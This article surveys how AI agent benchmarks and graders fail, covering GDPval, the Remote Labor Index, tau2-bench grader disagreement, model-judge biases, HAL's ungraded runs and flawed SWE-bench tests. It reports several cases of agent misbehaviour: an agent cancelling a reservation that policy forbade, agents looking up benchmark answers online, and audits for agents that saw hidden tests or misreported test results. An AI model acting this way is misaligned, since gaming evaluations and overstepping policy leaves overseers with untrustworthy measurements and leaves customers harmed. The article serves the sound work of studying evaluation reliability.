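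GDPval's blinding is better but incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who had graded a few dozen deliverables could probably have recognised some of the models' work. Asking the experts to guess which deliverable a person had made would have shown how well the blinding worked.

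It is less clear when a preference for polish is a bias, because layout is part of the job in a slide deck. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt about checking its work, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from other corrections, but the experts evidently cared about appearance.

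Polished work can hide a defect. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes an architecture project in which the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed this. GDPval's experts know the occupation and spend over an hour on each comparison, so they have a fair chance of finding such faults. The Remote Labor Index gives graders much less time, but the projects they pass are audited.

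Neither design scores appearance and substance separately. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, does so by comparing outputs once on presentation and again on analytical quality, and by applying a list of pass-or-fail checks to the content.

Graders can also differ in how strict they are. The Remote Labor Index guards against this by asking every grader the same question about a reasonable client, giving them common training and taking a majority vote. However, work that a client would accept but that is slightly worse than the professional's fits neither the first nor the second rating on its scale. Few deliverables were good enough for this to matter in 2025, but it could matter a lot now, given that "acceptable but subpar" was the most common description of GPT-5's losses on GDPval. GDPval has no common threshold for acceptable work, so each expert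 applies their own standards. Averaging over several experts evens out some of the differences.

Neither design has a control like the human-written changes in METR's second study. If graders compared a second professional's work with the first's, they would surely reject some of it, just as METR's maintainers rejected some of the human fixes. Without that rejection rate, nobody knows what score a competent human would get, and 100% is probably not a realistic ceiling.

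Ties also affect the comparison with people, because both benchmarks give a model full credit for work that is only as good as a professional's. If a model as good as the professionals tied 10% of the time and won half of the remaining comparisons, it would win or tie 55% of the time. A model that matched professionals on GDPval would therefore score somewhat above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time, was a little further from matching them than its distance from 50% suggests.

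### Replacing the experts with a model

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the comparisons on GDPval. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random votes would produce 56% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about two thirds of the experts' margin.

Even that comparison favors the automated grader, because the models usually lost. The paper lists win rates for four OpenAI models, which range from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5 and average 29%. On these four, a program that always preferred the professional's work would agree with the experts roughly 70% of the time, depending on the number of ties, but it would be useless because it would give every model a score of zero. A five-point gap in agreement is therefore weak evidence that the automated grader could replace the experts.

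The grader's agreement with people was lower on work by OpenAI's own strongest models, which may be a sign of the self-preference that other researchers have found in model judges. The grader also can't use the internet, handles sounds other than speech poorly and runs only Python code, so Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. They still recommend using human experts for grading.

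A more useful test is whether a model judge gives the same scores as people. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index with an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as people had. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33% for people.

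By the human graders' standard, at least 28 of the 43 passes it gave GPT-5.5 were wrong. It ranked the models nearly correctly (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help to show which of two models is better, but not how many projects either can complete. It had matched the overall pass rate on old models, but that did not show that it was passing the right deliverables.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because checking such work requires skill with professional software, which the agents doing the projects also lack. The newer agents' workflow may have contributed, because a second model critiqued each deliverable and the agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. A model is likely to approve work that another model has already approved, whether or not a client would accept it.

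GDPval-AA, a variant run by Artificial Analysis, uses models instead of human graders. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, agents with a command line and web access attempt OpenAI's tasks, and blind pairwise comparisons determine their Elo ratings. In Elo, a rating system from chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies one attempt at each of the 220 tasks and a panel of model judges.

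This makes it easy to add a model, but the ratings don't mean the same thing as OpenAI's win rates. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version placed the human experts' work at about 1,000 points. If a model scores above 1,000, the judges prefer its work to the experts', but human experts might not share that preference. OpenAI's figure of 66% can't show whether they would, because it applies to a different grader.

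### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since its release. The leaderboard doesn't give confidence intervals for the automation rate. The confidence intervals below were calculated with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for low rates, assuming the 240 projects are independent.

| Results published | Agent | Automation rate | 95% interval |
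|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 4–10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 35–48% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The two-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 amounts to five projects and could easily be luck, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is too large to be luck, since it means going from 6 projects to about 99.

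The scores rose partly because the models improved and partly because the agents were given more time, money and tools. In 2025 an agent could spend up to $30 per project, and the computer-use scaffold had a default limit of one hour. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when needed and the critic described above. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The Center for AI Safety made these changes to avoid understating what the models could do. The scores therefore measure the progress of complete systems, without separating out the models' contribution.

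A score of 41.3% means that on about two projects in five, the agent's work was judged at least as good as a paid professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The share of all remote work that AI can do could be higher or lower, because the benchmark leaves out some kinds of work. It excludes jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, which may well be harder for agents, and most content writing, because AI could already do much of it. The score also doesn't reflect how much each project cost. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the cost of the professionals' work ($1,720 of $143,991).

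The time an agent saves also depends on how long it takes to find out whether its work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who has a model try a task, reviews the result and does the whole job personally if the result falls short. Ignoring the model's own working time, which is short, the expected time is

review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

On GDPval's tasks, reviewing a model's output took an average of 109 minutes, and doing the work by hand took 404. The professional therefore saves time only if the model's win rate is above 109/404, or about 27%. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, and the researchers estimated that people using it would work just 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so people using it would have been slower than without it.

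Employees also have to do more than produce an acceptable file from a complete brief. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research, which requires the agents to gather much of the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

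## Customer-service conversations scored four ways

A program needs an answer key to check the changes an agent makes to an airline's database, but outside a benchmark nobody has written down what the database should contain after each conversation. Companies therefore often have a model read the transcript and judge whether the agent handled the request properly. A November 2026 study used both methods on the same conversations and found that they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

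### How tau2-bench works

The conversations came from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that describes the customer's situation and wishes. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools. In the airline tasks, it works with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, using six tools that read the data and six that change it. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 115 for an online shop and 114 for a phone company. In the phone-company tasks, the customer also has to take actions, such as turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

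For the airline and the shop, a program compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It can also check whether the agent told the customer certain facts. In many tasks the policy forbids what the customer wants, so the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged.

The simulated customer is another source of error. Barres and colleagues found that the customer had an error rate of 40% in the shop tasks and 16% in the phone tasks, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%. If the customer departs from the script, the agent can fail a task it would otherwise have handled correctly.

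### One cancelled reservation

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran all 50 airline tasks and 40 of the shop tasks with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each task had 24 attempts, some of them with extra safeguards on the agent, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Four graders scored every conversation:

1. The benchmark's own check compares the final database and the agent's actions with the answer key.
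2. The model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the messages and tool calls without the answer key or the policy. It reads each conversation twice and passes it if either reading results in a pass.
3. The judge with the policy is the same model with the same instructions, plus the full policy document.
4. The change rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one occurred. It uses no model.

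In one of the airline conversations, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent, GPT-4.1 mini, cancelled it without establishing that the conditions for a cancellation were met, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark's check failed the conversation because the final database was wrong. The change rule flagged a forbidden change because the task called for none, but the model judge passed the conversation.

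The judge was given the list of tool calls, which included the cancellation, but not the airline policy that forbade it. The judge that had the policy still passed all 11 of the forbidden changes that human annotators later confirmed in a sample. Im doesn't report how it graded this particular conversation.

The benchmark's standard agent made forbidden changes like this in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of shop conversations, probably because fewer shop tasks require a refusal.

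### A judge that repeats its mistakes

The model judge gave the same verdict on both readings 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's check on only 56.2% of conversations. Nearly all the disagreement was in one direction. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the check failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that the check passed.

By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. A program that printed "pass" every time would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the benchmark's check 53% of the time, so the judge's 56.2% is only about 3 percentage points better. Cohen's kappa for the judge and the check is about 0.07.

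The judge passed so many conversations that its two readings would agree about 90% of the time by chance, but kappa is still about 0.8, so it tended to fail the same few conversations both times. Its verdicts were reliable but not valid. Taking a majority vote over ten readings of each conversation would hardly help, because the judge would make the same mistakes on almost every reading.

### What two people thought

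The benchmark's check could itself be wrong, so Im and a second annotator labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. For each one they answered three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They didn't see the answer key, the name of the agent's model or any grader's verdict. Im weighted the results so that the sample would represent all 2,160 conversations. On whether the agent handled the request correctly, the graders compared with the annotators as follows:

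| Grader | Agreement with the annotators | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's check | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Change rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

The false passes and false fails are shares of all conversations, which makes the judge look better than it was. The annotators thought the agent had mishandled about 43% of the conversations, and the judge passed roughly 92% of those. The benchmark's check is also an imperfect standard, because it rejected about a fifth of the conversations that the annotators considered correct.

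The judge passed all 11 confirmed forbidden changes. Im suspected it might have missed some evidence because the study had shortened long transcripts and tool results, so Im ran it again on the full text. This time it passed 10 of the 11, and the judge with the policy again passed all 11. Eleven is a small number, but a judge that catches a quarter of forbidden changes would have only about a 4% chance of missing all 11.

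The change rule was bound to catch all 11, because Im counted a conversation among them only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the rule detects. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The benchmark's check failed 40 of these, the change rule 24, the judge with the policy 9 and the model judge 8. In most of the cases that the rule missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Someone also has to specify for each task whether a change should occur, though a company could do that for each type of request with far less work than writing a full answer key.

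### Why kappa stayed low

The human labels are the weakest part of the study. One of the two annotators was Im, who had designed the comparison, and the other was a colleague at the same company. The annotators could not see the graders' verdicts, so they could not copy them, but Im still knew what kind of error the study was meant to find. The annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations and settled these cases by discussion.

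They agreed 84.2% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (a kappa of 0.69) and 75.0% on whether it was right to change the database (a kappa of 0.48). They agreed less often on whether the agent had complied with policy, at 65.0% of conversations in the first round. They then met and decided to judge compliance as of the end of the conversation, disregarding any mistakes the agent had corrected by then. When they relabelled all 120 conversations independently, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly from 0.317 to 0.306.

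To see why, we can rearrange the formula for kappa to find the chance agreement:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Chance agreement | 49% | 63% |
| Actual disagreements | 42 | 31 |
| Disagreements expected by chance | About 61 | About 45 |
| Kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |

The new criterion was more lenient, and both annotators called more conversations compliant. Im's statistics imply that the average share labelled compliant rose from about 57% to about 76%. This change reduced the number of disagreements expected by chance by about a quarter, and the actual number fell by about as much. In both rounds, the annotators disagreed a little under 70% as often as expected by chance, so they had become no better at agreeing on which conversations broke the policy.

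Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when one answer dominates, so Im also reported Gwet's AC1, which is calculated with a lower estimate of chance agreement in such cases. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The two statistics differ in how much weight they give to agreement on the easy, compliant cases. For an evaluation meant to find violations, kappa is probably the better guide.

A program that always answered "compliant" would have matched the annotators on policy compliance 68.8% of the time, and none of the four graders did better. Because the labels are so uncertain, this result is weak evidence of which grader judges compliance best. The finding about forbidden changes is more reliable, because 10 of the 11 changes remained when Im dropped every label that the annotators had needed to discuss, and the judge had passed all 10.

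### Stronger judges and the policy document

GPT-4.1 mini is a small, old model, so Im also tried GPT-4.1 and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on the full text of the 120 labelled conversations. The annotators had judged 55 of them correct on all three questions.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) | Agreement on whether the agent handled the request correctly |
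|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Change rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Benchmark's check | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations. A program that failed every conversation would also catch all 11. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better overall. Its false passes (13.1% of conversations) and false fails (13.2%) almost cancelled out, so its pass rate would have been nearly right even though it misjudged about a quarter of the conversations.

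*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the strictness. Li gave four judges the policy and 1,240 conversations from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agents. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude's according to the database. Three of the judges also rated GPT-4o lower, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points higher than Claude. The policy tells agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o much less often, but the database check doesn't test for it. When GPT-6 Sol failed Claude conversations that the database check had passed, 31.7% of its explanations cited this rule.

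GPT-6 Sol had found real violations, but it applied a stricter standard than the database check. GPT-5.6 Sol may have done the same in Im's study, where the annotators had agreed to forgive mistakes that the agent later corrected. Whether the judge is too strict depends on how much the company cares about the rule the agent broke. The company needs to specify in the judge's instructions which violations should fail a conversation.

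### Twelve judges and 1,302 web runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger set of human labels, for agents that use websites. It covers 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, with tasks such as finding a particular phone in an online marketplace and making an offer for it. Six experts on web agents judged whether each run had succeeded. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.78 by Li's calculation), which makes these labels a more reliable standard than Im's.

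The researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 model judges and with the benchmarks' usual fixed scoring rules. Precision is the share of runs a grader passed that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of runs the experts passed that the grader also passed. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of successes the grader reported to successes the experts counted.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
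|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, the most precise judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, the judge with the highest recall | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, the least precise judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

GPT-4o, for example, would find 83 of the 100 real successes but also count 36 failures as successes. The rules had the opposite fault and missed 44 of the 100 successes, because an agent can complete a task in a way the rule's author didn't foresee. No judge was best on all five benchmarks.

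These judges were less likely to pass a failed run than the one in Im's main experiment, perhaps because a failed web run often visibly makes no progress, while an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation seems helpful. But even the most precise judge was wrong about three in ten of the runs it passed.

### Position, length and self-preference

Researchers have found several biases in model judges. Position bias, which affects comparisons, is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, such as first of two. An evaluator can largely cancel it by showing each pair in both orders. It can't explain Im's results, because the judge there read one conversation at a time. Length bias is a preference for longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality. Self-preference is a tendency to favour output from the judge's own model or a related one.

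Bias does more damage than random error. Mishler's post for the software company TensorZero, *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, reports that an automatic evaluator's scores for single games of Wordle had a correlation of only 0.41 with the actual results. When Mishler averaged the scores over many games, the correlation across different versions of the agent was 0.96. Averaging would not have removed a bias towards the worse agent.

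Recent evidence of self-preference is mixed. Li re-analysed the AgentRewardBench data and found that a Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. All 15 automatic graders, whoever made them, were more lenient than average towards Claude's failures and stricter towards Llama's. The Claude judge may therefore have accepted Claude's failures more often because something about them was convincing to every grader.

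Claude was the strongest of the four agents and Llama the weakest, which suggested that judges find it harder to spot the failures of better agents. Li tested this on code changes written by 35 agents for SWE-bench Verified. Three judges read each change without running it. For a typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66% of the changes that had failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. On the same tasks, all three accepted failures from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the weaker half.

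This bias can exaggerate progress. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold, the share of changes that passed the tests rose by 4.0 points, which could have been luck. In the judges' scores, the improvement was 10 to 16 points. A company can't fix this by measuring a judge's error rate on the old version and using it to correct the new version's score. When Li tried this, the average error in the comparisons rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. It is safer to check a sample of both versions' current work against a trusted standard.

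Li also tested whether an agent's account of its work affects the judge's verdict. For 2,100 combinations of agent and task, each judge saw the code change alone, with the agent's real closing message, and with a message by the same agent about a different task. The real message changed the rate of false passes by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and the irrelevant one changed it by less than a point. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero. The irrelevant message made the text longer without adding information, so length alone did not seem to affect the verdicts, although the experiment didn't test whether the judges prefer longer code.

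### Conversations that counted as failures without a grade

A score can also be wrong because the grader never ran. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, is a public ranking of many models tested with the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. One of the benchmarks was the airline part of the original tau-bench. On the 41 tasks that require reading or changing the database, HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than a scaffold designed for the benchmark. This gap seemed to show that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

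Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grading. Tau-bench grades a conversation only once it formally ends, when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without waiting for the signal, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the conversation as a failure. Only 51% of this scaffold's conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the specialised one.

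Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the ungraded conversations. The general-purpose scaffold's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. These count as passes as long as the database stays unchanged, so an agent could pass without accomplishing much. On tasks that require changing the database, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but the 23 extra passes are more convincing because the agent made the required change in all of them.

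The ungraded conversations were a problem only on HAL, but Liu found a different problem when regrading saved tau2-bench conversations with newer versions of the benchmark's software. For four sets of phone-company conversations, the software failed to recognise how the agent had been set up and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed them as ordinary results.

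HAL's maintainers reproduced Liu's findings about their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but as of early November they had not corrected the published numbers. Liu recommends reporting the share of conversations graded beside every score. A reader who saw "30% passed, 51% graded" would know to ask about the other 49%. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, counts an answer as incorrect if the grader's reply is unreadable, but also asks evaluators to report how many runs they attempted, scored and failed to score.

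### Using models to read transcripts

People could find many of these faults by reading transcripts, but there is too much to read. HAL's 21,730 runs contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of exchanges with models. That is about 115,000 tokens per run, as much text as a novel. Much of it is repetition, because the model receives the earlier steps again at each new step. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

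Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5, through a tool called Docent, to check 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. They wrote specific questions, such as whether the agent had repeated the same failed action, and refined them after seeing the results. They found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. They also found that one tau-bench scaffold gave the agent examples from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard the results.

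They checked samples of the transcripts that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the question. They did not check the transcripts it hadn't flagged, so nobody knows how many problems it missed. On one question, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with each other (kappa 0.82), but two models can make the same mistakes. Even so, this is a safer use of a model than asking it for a final verdict, because the questions are narrower than "did the agent succeed?" and a person can check each flag against the transcript.

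The records also need checking. Tau-bench's grader carries out the correct actions itself to work out the correct final database. HAL's archive listed these actions among the agent's own in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list showed the complete correct solution. A person or model relying on those lists would have credited the agent with the grader's work.

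*UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that converse with a simulated user, uses both an auditing agent and human readers. The auditing agent checks every run against 13 items, including whether the coding agent saw the hidden tests or misreported a test result. After each batch, people read transcripts and add rules for any new kinds of failure, which takes about one person-day. The auditors mark a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict.

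## Coding tests that rejected correct work and accepted incomplete work

Li's experiments on SWE-bench Verified counted a model judge as wrong whenever it accepted a change that had failed the benchmark's hidden tests. But those tests are sometimes wrong themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, reported serious flaws in at least 82 of its 500 tasks. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after judging about 30% of that benchmark's tasks to be broken.

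### How reviewers chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench understated models' abilities, so in 2024 it worked with the benchmark's creators to make SWE-bench Verified. In one of the original tasks, a scikit-learn user noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether this was intended. The hidden test passes only if the function warns that the setting is deprecated (due for removal), in the exact words the project's programmers chose while discussing the fix. An agent that made the setting work would fail, and so would one that gave the right warning in different words.

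To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 programmers screen a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three programmers rated each task separately, from 0 to 3, for a vague description and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the screened tasks. Reviewers had found unfair tests in 61.1% and vague descriptions in 38.3%. OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so. GPT-4o's best score on these 500 was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

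The reviewers had no rating for tests that accept bad work. They could mention the problem in a free-text box, but they were mainly screening for tests that reject correct work.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. OpenAI ran its older o3 model 64 times on the benchmark's problems and selected 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

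They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required code details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

The code checker Pylint, for example, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are labels marking a variable as text, a number and so on. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the user's report, but the hidden test file begins by importing get_annotation from a particular file in Pylint. If the function isn't there, Python stops with an error before running any of the tests in the file. An agent could make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail because it had given its function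 another name.

The SymPy example has a different flaw, which is that its tests check for fixes the agent wasn't asked to make. The algebra library's function nthroot_mod(a, n, p) looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17) should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The pull request that fixed this bug also addressed two other bug reports about the same function. The tests cover all three reports, but the agent sees only the one about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

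Models sometimes passed such tasks anyway, probably because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter called edit_only that the description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. For some tasks, all of them could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the description.

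The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%, partly because three people had screened every task. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench page. The true number could be higher than 82, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. o3 solved those consistently, so it's possible to pass their tests, but some of the tests may accept incomplete work.

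Many flaws got past the three reviewers, even though any one of them could veto a task, because most of the tasks they started with were bad. If 1,250 of the 1,699 tasks were flawed and each reviewer had a 60% chance of noticing, all three would miss 6.4% of the flawed tasks (0.4 cubed). That is 80 tasks, or about 15% of those left after screening.

### Why METR found only one wrong rejection

In its study of maintainers, METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one of 27 issues, or 3.7%. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4%, which is the share of tasks, in a subset chosen for being hard, whose tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted issues on which the tests did reject a change that a maintainer would have merged. A strict test can cause that error only if the agent writes a fix that works and that a maintainer would merge, and the maintainers had other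 reasons for turning down most of the working fixes they saw.

METR found one wrong rejection. By a rough calculation, it should have expected about two, a difference that chance could easily explain. Its five models failed an average of about 210 tasks per 500. If those included all 82 flawed tasks, about two in five failures were on flawed tasks, which would be ten or eleven of METR's 27 issues. If the agents had written working code for half of these, and the maintainers had merged it at the same 39% rate as the AI changes that passed the tests, they would have merged about two.

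METR's sample was also small and not random. The 31 changes it used came from a pilot and a later check, and none were for Pylint or SymPy. The wrong-rejection rate of one in 27 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 19%. Correcting for wrong rejections barely changed METR's merge rates, but this result isn't good evidence that the tests are fair across the whole benchmark.

### SWE-Bench Pro

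Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to fix several of these problems. The benchmark, from Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The human fixes average 107 lines across four files. To reduce the chance that models had trained on the answers, the researchers took the public tasks from projects whose licences set conditions on reusing the code in commercial products.

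Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent failures like the one on the Pylint task. They had people rewrite each description, add a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, name the functions and classes that the tests relied on. People also checked the tests and dropped any that were irrelevant or too broad. The added detail makes the tasks easier in one respect. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure whether a model can carry out a detailed specification rather than work out what a vague request means.

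When OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, it said that models seemed to have memorised much less of it. A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. Lenient tests were among the most common problems. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent had to let invited users register without an email address, but every test supplied one, so an agent could pass without adding the feature.

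The post also describes a test that requires a bug. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark's test predates the fix.

Many of the added requirements went far beyond what the tests check. They described details of the human programmer's code that an agent could ignore without changing the verdict.

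### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code, which helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could have inferred. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
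- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the human fix before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Three usually cause false fails and one causes false passes.

| Flaw | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests insist on details that the task doesn't specify | Pylint's tests need a function called get_annotation | False fail |
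| An underspecified prompt leaves out requirements that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | SymPy's tests cover three bugs and the description one | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | NodeBB's tests never try to register without an email address | False pass |
| A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | A task's description asks for one space and its test expects two | False fail |

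The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the last example, which comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue. A contradiction can also cause a false pass, as when an agent that left Flipt's operator broken would satisfy that part of the test.

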